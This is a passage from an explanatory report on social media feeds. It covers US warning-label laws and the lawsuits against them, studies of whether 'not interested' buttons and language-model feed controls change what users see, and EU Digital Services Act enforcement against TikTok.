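Minnesota's rules are the broadest. *Mental Health Warning Label* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025) requires a label to appear every time someone opens a platform and stay until they leave or acknowledge the potential for harm and choose to continue. The label must also give details of a crisis helpline, and users can't turn it off. NetChoice reads the law as covering at least Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, X, YouTube, Snapchat, Reddit, Pinterest, Discord, Tumblr and Nextdoor.

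TikTok and Snapchat users would therefore see the same label, although the 100-day Dutch study linked the two apps to happiness in opposite directions. Users would not learn from the label about that difference, or about which kinds of use on either app are worth cutting.

### The label that mentioned the feed

For a few months in 2026, Minnesota had warning labels that taught people something about feeds. The state's health department first gave platforms a choice of several messages, some of which MPR News' *Tech industry sues to stop Minnesota’s social media health warning law* (2026) reproduces. One warned that an app may repeatedly show similar or upsetting content, and advised people to mute, unfollow or press "not interested" to change what they see. Another warned that infinite scrolling and autoplay can make it hard to stop. Others were about comparing oneself with edited pictures.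 Minnesota Lawyer (2026) quotes a message that opened with a question about whether the reader felt stuck online.

NetChoice sued at the end of April, and on 1 June the department replaced all of these with a single text. The new text, in the Minnesota Department of Health's *Minnesota Social Media Mental Health Warning Label Guidelines* (2026), states that some studies have linked too much social media use to symptoms such as anxiety and depression, and to harm to diet, sleep and body image. It does not mention feeds or like counts. The department may have made the change because a statement that some studies have found a link is easier to defend in court.

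The withdrawn message about repeated content was the only one that paired a fact about the ranking with an action. It was vague, and users who try "not interested" often see no result, but it was at least about the feed. The replacement implies only one remedy, using social media less, without indicating how much is too much.

New York's warning label bill originally listed like counts among the features it targeted, along with algorithmic feeds, push notifications, autoplay and infinite scroll, according to JURIST's *New York governor signs bill requiring warning labels on addictive social media*. The governor negotiated an amendment before signing the bill in December 2025, and the press release in Orleans Hub's *NY will require warning labels on social media platforms for young users* (2025) lists only addictive feeds, autoplay and infinite scroll. The listed features determine which platforms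 must carry a label, but the label won't necessarily explain any of them. The bill's sponsors described the label as highlighting the Surgeon General's findings on excessive use.

California's lawmakers set the wording of the state's social media warning label. It says that social media may benefit some young people but is associated with significant mental health harms and hasn't been proven safe for them. It doesn't mention feeds or likes.

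A different Minnesota law would come closer to teaching users how feeds work, because it requires platforms to disclose publicly how their recommendation algorithms evaluate content. NetChoice sued over that law too, and the judge had not ruled by late April 2026.

### Why the courts care about the evidence

American law generally bars the government from forcing companies to deliver its message, but courts are more lenient about disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. The dispute is largely about whether the warnings qualify as such disclosures. Goldman (2025) explains in *Colorado's Mandatory Social Media "Warning Labels" Are Unconstitutional* that the Colorado court found they did not, applied its strictest test and concluded that the law failed. The Center for Democracy & Technology and other digital rights groups also called the required message "neither factual nor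 uncontroversial" in a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026).

Minnesota's attorney general argues that the label regulates commercial speech, which has less protection, and asked the court to dismiss the case in July 2026, according to MLex (2026). The attorney general's office held off enforcing the law in the meantime. MPR News checked several sites on the day the law took effect and found no labels (*Pop-up warnings on social media?*, 2026). NetChoice says the state has other ways to persuade people, including digital literacy lessons in schools.

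NetChoice has an obvious interest in a remedy that its members don't have to display, but the trials and diary studies do give critics of warning labels some support. These studies mostly find small average effects that differ from person to person and perhaps from month to month, which is hard to convey in a sentence that is short, accurate and alarming enough to notice. Minnesota's current text is accurate because it is weak. Researchers have tested a much clearer message, that using social media "causes sleep problems", but it states as a fact about everyone what 45 percent of American teenagers say about themselves.

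### Testing the labels

The best test so far is by Anna Grummon, Thomas Robinson and colleagues, reported in Stanford's *Warning labels could curb young people's social media use* (2026). They showed 15 messages, in random order and formatted as if on an Instagram page, to 1,012 people aged 13 to 29. Thirteen were health warnings, including California's. One suggested taking a break from the screen, much like a message TikTok uses, and one was about seat belts. Participants rated how much each message discouraged them from wanting to use social media and how much it raised their awareness of the harms.

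The table gives the differences in average ratings from HealthDay's *Social media warnings could discourage use among teens young adults* (2026).

| Comparison | Discourages use | Raises awareness of harms |
|---|---|---|
| All warnings, including the break message, against the seat belt message | 0.32 to 0.62 | 0.19 to 0.63 |
| Health warnings against the break message | 0.16 to 0.30, except addiction (0.07) | 0.21 to 0.44 |

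Messages about general mental health, depression and anxiety did best. Teenagers and young adults gave similar ratings. California's text did about as well as the other health warnings despite being longer.

The comparison with seat belts sets a low bar, because a message about seat belts gives people no reason to lose interest in Instagram. The advantage is about half as large against the break message, which is a fairer comparison. Participants also saw all 15 messages one after another, so they could easily guess what the researchers were comparing.

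Participants rated how much a warning message raised their awareness, which Stanford's account describes as a boost in their knowledge of the risks. These ratings have the same weakness as people's ratings of their own knowledge of algorithms. Someone who came away wrongly believing that half of all users become depressed could still have rated the message as highly informative. A test of knowledge would have asked participants afterwards what the warning had claimed, or how large they thought the risk was.

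The researchers did not measure use, and Grummon says that more tests are needed. Labels on tobacco and alcohol do change behaviour on average, but they are printed on the packaging, while the social media warnings would be pop-ups. Someone who opens an app 20 times a day would dismiss Minnesota's label about 7,300 times a year, and people usually stop reading a message they dismiss that often. The ratings reflect people's reactions to seeing the message for the first time.

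The study also did not measure how the warnings made people feel, though there is some reason to worry about this. Grummon suspects the mental health messages did well because people can imagine such harm happening to their friends or themselves. A label could therefore strengthen teenagers' belief that social media is bad for everyone else without changing their view of their own use. It could also make the same half-hour of scrolling feel worse if people had just clicked a button accepting the risk.

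If the courts allow it, social media platforms will start showing warning labels in California and New York on 1 January 2027. Researchers could compare phone logs and mood reports from teenagers there with those from teenagers in states without labels, before and after the change. They would need to start collecting baseline data within weeks.

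## What controls over the feed change

Unlike a warning label, a control lets people learn about their feed by trying something and watching what happens. Someone who presses "not interested" on three dieting videos and then sees fewer of them has learned what the button does and that the feed responds to them. Some Facebook users in the 2013 study had found out about the filter in a similar way.

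A control can teach users about their feed only if they can find it easily, it works, and its effect is large and quick enough to see. Users who can't see the effect can't tell a working control from a broken one, which may be why most participants in the workshops by Milton and colleagues thought their controls did nothing.

### YouTube's buttons in 2022

Two studies of YouTube from around 2022 seem to disagree completely about its "Not interested" button.

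Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, a report for the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, studied 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to each recommended YouTube video. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer one of YouTube's own buttons, which the extension pressed in the background whenever the volunteer clicked "Stop Recommending". They counted "bad recommendations", meaning later recommended videos similar to one the volunteer had rejected.

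For *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), Liu, Wu and Resnick ran 140 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, which raised that topic's share of the account's homepage to between 20 and 37 percent. The account then repeated a single action 40 times to try to remove the topic.

The table sets the liu results beside those in Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, the online summary of the volunteer study.

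| Action | Bad recommendations prevented (volunteers) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (automated accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Removing a video from the watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Disliking | 12% | 30% or 45%, depending on which videos |

The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly on one topic and watched nothing in between, while the volunteers pressed it on whatever annoyed them and kept using YouTube. Liu and colleagues also checked the homepage right after the last press, whereas unwanted videos had months to return to the volunteers' recommendations. One volunteer removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of videos with nearly identical titles, including the rejected one.

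Those titles suggest why blocking a channel worked best for the volunteers. If the videos most similar to a rejected one tend to come from the same channel, blocking that channel stops them. The topics in the other study were spread over many channels, so blocking one left many others to recommend.

Pressing "Not interested" once probably changes little, but pressing it repeatedly on one subject can probably clear most of that subject from the homepage. The button had no significant effect on the videos that YouTube suggests beside the one that is playing. Someone who checks only there might conclude that the buttons do nothing, which neither study supports.

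Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube. They weighted the answers to match YouTube's adult users and found that 44 percent had not known the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who knew of it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83 percent had used it on them. These users rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5, while users of "Don't recommend channel" rated that button at 4.10. In the tests with automated accounts, however, "Not interested" had been the more effective of the two.

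People may prefer the channel button because its effect is easy to notice. After an account blocked a channel, that channel almost disappeared from the account's homepage. "Not interested" reduces recommendations on a subject across many channels, which is a bigger change but harder to notice.

### The same button on TikTok

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) is a newer, better controlled test. The researchers trained an account on a topic in TikTok's phone app, recorded the data the app sent to TikTok, and replayed that data from new accounts. This gave them several accounts with the same viewing history, which they could then treat differently.

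In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, two copies of a cooking account kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two watched each one before marking it "not interested". Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5 percent of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16 percent for those that skipped and 4.75 percent for those that used the button. The last share was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history, so the button outweighed the viewing.

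The researchers then ran 15 rounds with cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button worked better than skipping in ten rounds and about equally well in the other five.

Next, some accounts went back to watching the topic. It returned in 11 of the 15 rounds for accounts that had only skipped, and in five for those that had used the button. Most people would want a feed to respond to a renewed interest in cooking. This is less welcome for someone trying to give up betting, who may press the button when calm and watch a clip about betting odds when tired. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self would press the button and the impulsive self would undo its effect.

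TikTok's button is hard to find because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger down on the video. The researchers also warn that real people are less persistent than the accounts in the study and have more than one interest, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

### How large a change has to be before anyone notices

Feeds vary by chance, so a control can work without its user being able to tell. Suppose a topic makes up a share $p_1$ of someone's feed before they use a control and $p_2$ afterwards, and they compare $n$ videos from before with $n$ from after. The real change is about twice as large as the typical chance difference when

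$$n \approx \frac{4\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The table applies this to a topic that starts at 30.5 percent of the feed, as cooking did on TikTok. The last two rows use the volunteers' YouTube results to show how controls of that strength would affect such a topic.

| Control | Topic's share afterwards | Videos to compare before and after |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" on TikTok, pressed every time | 4.75% | 16 |
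| Skipping on TikTok | 16% | 66 |
| A control that prevents 43% of unwanted videos | 17% | 83 |
| A control that prevents 11% of unwanted videos | 27% | about 1,500 |

A user could notice the strongest of these effects within a few minutes of scrolling. They could notice the weakest only by keeping a tally, so they might reasonably find that control useless even though it does change the feed. The calculation also makes all four effects seem easier to notice than they are, because it assumes that the feed changes immediately.

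### Controls that take requests

The buttons on YouTube and TikTok apply to one video at a time. Since late 2025, Instagram and Threads have let people describe what they want to see, and language models interpret the request. The table draws mainly on Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution*, which reprints a TechCrunch overview from June 2026.

| Control | Available since | What the user can do |
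|---|---|---|
| TikTok, "Manage Topics" | 2024 | Move a slider for broad topics such as sport or food; filter out keywords and, since 2025, their synonyms |
| Instagram, "Your Algorithm" | December 2025 for Reels, June 2026 for the main feed and Explore | See the topics Instagram has inferred, and ask for more or less of any topic |
| Threads, "Dear Algo" | February 2026 | Ask for more or less of something in a public post, for three days |
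| Threads, "Your Algo" | June 2026 | Make the same request privately, for one, three or seven days |

Instagram's control reveals the most about the ranking. AFP's *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025) reports that it lists the subjects Instagram thinks a person cares about, based on what they have watched. Social Media Today's *Instagram rolls out algorithm control option to all English speaking users* notes that tapping a subject brings up examples of the videos it covers. A user who finds "diet tips" on the list without ever having liked such a video has good evidence that Instagram treats watching as a sign of interest. But the list doesn't show which videos put the subject there or how much each one mattered.

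Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that people type "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by their request, and that they can repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed. A request lasts three days. People who want a lasting change have to interact with the new posts, according to Briefly's *Threads' new 'Dear Algo' feature*, so engagement still determines the feed in the long run. The long-term effect of asking to see less of something is harder to predict, because there are no new posts to interact with.

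Having to post in public also shuts out the people with most to gain, a problem the private version removes. Participants in the workshops by Milton and colleagues already worried that their feeds might reveal a mental illness to bystanders, and few would want to announce that they needed fewer posts about self-harm.

There is little evidence on whether these tools work. Meta's announcement gives no measurements. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that Meta did not disclose how much weight a request gets relative to other signals, or how the system handles conflicting requests. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter who edited the list of topics was surprised at how quickly the feed seemed to adjust, but found a skiing clip under "snowboarding". Small mismatches like this matter for learning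 how a feed ranks posts, because in the experiment on predicting ranking rules, people succeeded only when the system applied a concept as they would.

Outsiders could test the tools by copying accounts, as the TikTok researchers did, and making a request from only some of the copies. Companies could measure the effect more easily, but they might judge it by engagement. Ammon News describes the tools as a way to boost engagement, and by that measure a request that led people to scroll for longer would be a success whether or not they were glad of it.

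### Asking people while they scroll

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for controlling YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts. The extension is based on the idea that people discover what they want while watching, and don't have a finished list of preferences to type in.

Users of the extension write short preferences, such as "see more science facts" or "avoid video games". If someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, the extension suggests a preference to avoid gaming. When a video only partly fits a preference, it asks the user whether the video should count as a match.

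Compass then removes unwanted videos before they appear. If fewer than 6 percent of the videos over 48 hours match something the user wants more of, it searches for such videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. This sends YouTube engagement signals that reflect the viewing habits the user would like to have. If YouTube responds slowly, Compass inserts matching videos itself.

The researchers tested it with 15 people for ten days. Eight had the full version, and the other seven had a version without prompts, in which they had to open a separate page to change their preferences or trigger another round of steering.

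| Average per person | Full version | Version without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Times they refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that matched what they wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

One person in the second group forgot that the extension existed, and called it "out of sight, out of mind".

The trial's design partly explains the gap in refinements, since only one group kept getting invitations to refine. The better match probably came more from the automatic steering than from anything people learned, because the full version ran about 21 rounds of simulated viewing per person, compared with six in the other version. Users of the full version felt more in control, but they were no more aware of what they were consuming, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much unwanted content they saw.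 The trial did not measure mood.

People with the full version pressed YouTube's existing "like" and "dislike" buttons significantly more often. Barua and colleagues think this is because a press had a visible result (a new preference appeared), whereas on plain YouTube a press changes the feed later and without any visible sign. They suggest that people need to see a control's effect before they feel it is worth using. The study had fifteen participants, recruited through personal contacts at a university, so it can't establish this, but the explanation fits the YouTube survey, where people trusted the button whose effect they could check.

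### Interviewing people about their ideal feed

Another obstacle is that people struggle to say what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 Americans to describe a feed they would like, and a language model then built it from posts on Bluesky, a network that lets users create their own feeds. A chatbot then interviewed half of the participants about the feed's purpose, subjects and tone. The other half got written advice to think about the same things and described their feed again. Everyone compared their first feed with their second without being told which was which.

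After the interview, 48 percent preferred the second feed, 29 percent preferred the first and 23 percent had no preference. After the written advice, the split was nearly even, with 33 percent preferring the second feed and 28 percent the first. One participant had asked for news about "my community", and only the interview established that this meant northeast Ohio. The written advice raised the same issues but rarely led people to write anything very different. That is discouraging for lessons that give people a checklist to apply on their own.

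The interview also made people more critical of their feeds. They rated the posts in their first feed lower than the other group rated theirs, although both groups had written the descriptions used for those feeds before the interview. Popowski and colleagues think the interview made people reflect more deeply on what they wanted to see. If so, a control that helps people learn their own preferences could make them less happy with their current feed, at least until it improves. Some people also found the interview feed repetitive. The study covered only one sitting with 20 posts per feed, so it can't show which feed people would have gone back to.

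The interview covered tone and purpose, while the controls on Instagram and TikTok are mostly about subjects. Compass users also wrote preferences about subjects, rarely about pace, variety or compulsive use. A person who can't stop scrolling at midnight may get a feed full of their favourite subjects and stay up later.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a legal right to some control over their feeds. Article 27 requires online platforms, except the smallest, to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. Under Article 38, very large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. A platform counts as very large if 10 percent of the EU's population visit it each month, and the European Commission enforces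 the Act against such platforms (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the list in August 2026.

This kind of disclosure may not teach users much. Readers of the three-step summary in Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system* learn that a system ranks the feed based partly on engagement, but not how an angry comment would affect the ranking.

The option without profiling could teach people more, because they can switch between the two versions of the feed and compare them, much as participants in the 2013 Facebook study did. This works only if the option is easy to find and stays on. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, adopted in September 2026, advise platforms to present the options equally, not to nudge people towards profiling and to honour their choice. Platforms should also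 stop collecting data to profile users while the option without profiling is on. Better access would not necessarily make people happier, judging by the two-week experiment on TikTok's version of this option.

In early November 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the "rabbit hole" effect of its "For You" feed. This latest case about a feed rests on other parts of the Act, Articles 34 and 35, which oblige very large platforms to assess and mitigate the risks their systems create (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The Commission had issued preliminary findings about TikTok's addictive design in February and about the protection of minors in July.

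According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission objects that when a user repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, TikTok's system treats this as a positive sign and recommends more. This resembles the workshop participants' complaint that platforms can't tell satisfied watching from enraged watching. TikTok disputes the findings, which could lead to a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the German campaign group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts this as the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok and says the company has so far faced no far-reaching consequences.

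### Who does the work

Critics object that user controls give people a job that platforms could do themselves. The evidence that people don't do this job is fairly strong. Barua and colleagues review research showing that people rarely discover feed settings, forget the ones they have used, and seldom build their own feeds even where a platform allows it. In their own trial, people who received no prompts steered their feeds fewer than twice each on average. A volunteer in the Mozilla study complained of having to "routinely" prune the recommendations.

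Adjusting a feed is probably hardest for the people it harms most. Someone who is depressed and scrolling at two in the morning is poorly placed to open a menu and reject videos one by one. Companies can also cite a control as proof that users chose what they see, even if few people use it.

The effort a control requires depends on its design. In the first TikTok test, rejecting every cooking video took about ten presses per 200 videos, which is bearable if the button is easy to reach. A person who relied only on "Dear Algo" would have to renew a request about 120 times a year, while a slider that keeps its setting takes a minute to adjust.

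Barua and colleagues propose to relieve users of the burden of upkeep with software that corrects the feed whenever it drifts. This seems to work, but users may never learn how their own habits were changing the feed. The paper cites earlier research in which automatically tracking people's behaviour removed the benefit they got from tracking it themselves. Someone who mainly wants to stop seeing dieting videos is still better off with the automatic corrections.

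Another reply is that platforms still need users' input, because no single default would suit people who want different things from their feeds and react to them differently.

This is a good argument for offering controls, but it doesn't justify a harmful default, and most people will keep the default. Articles 27 and 38 help users who look for a choice. If the Commission's finding against TikTok stands, the company would have to change the feed for all users.
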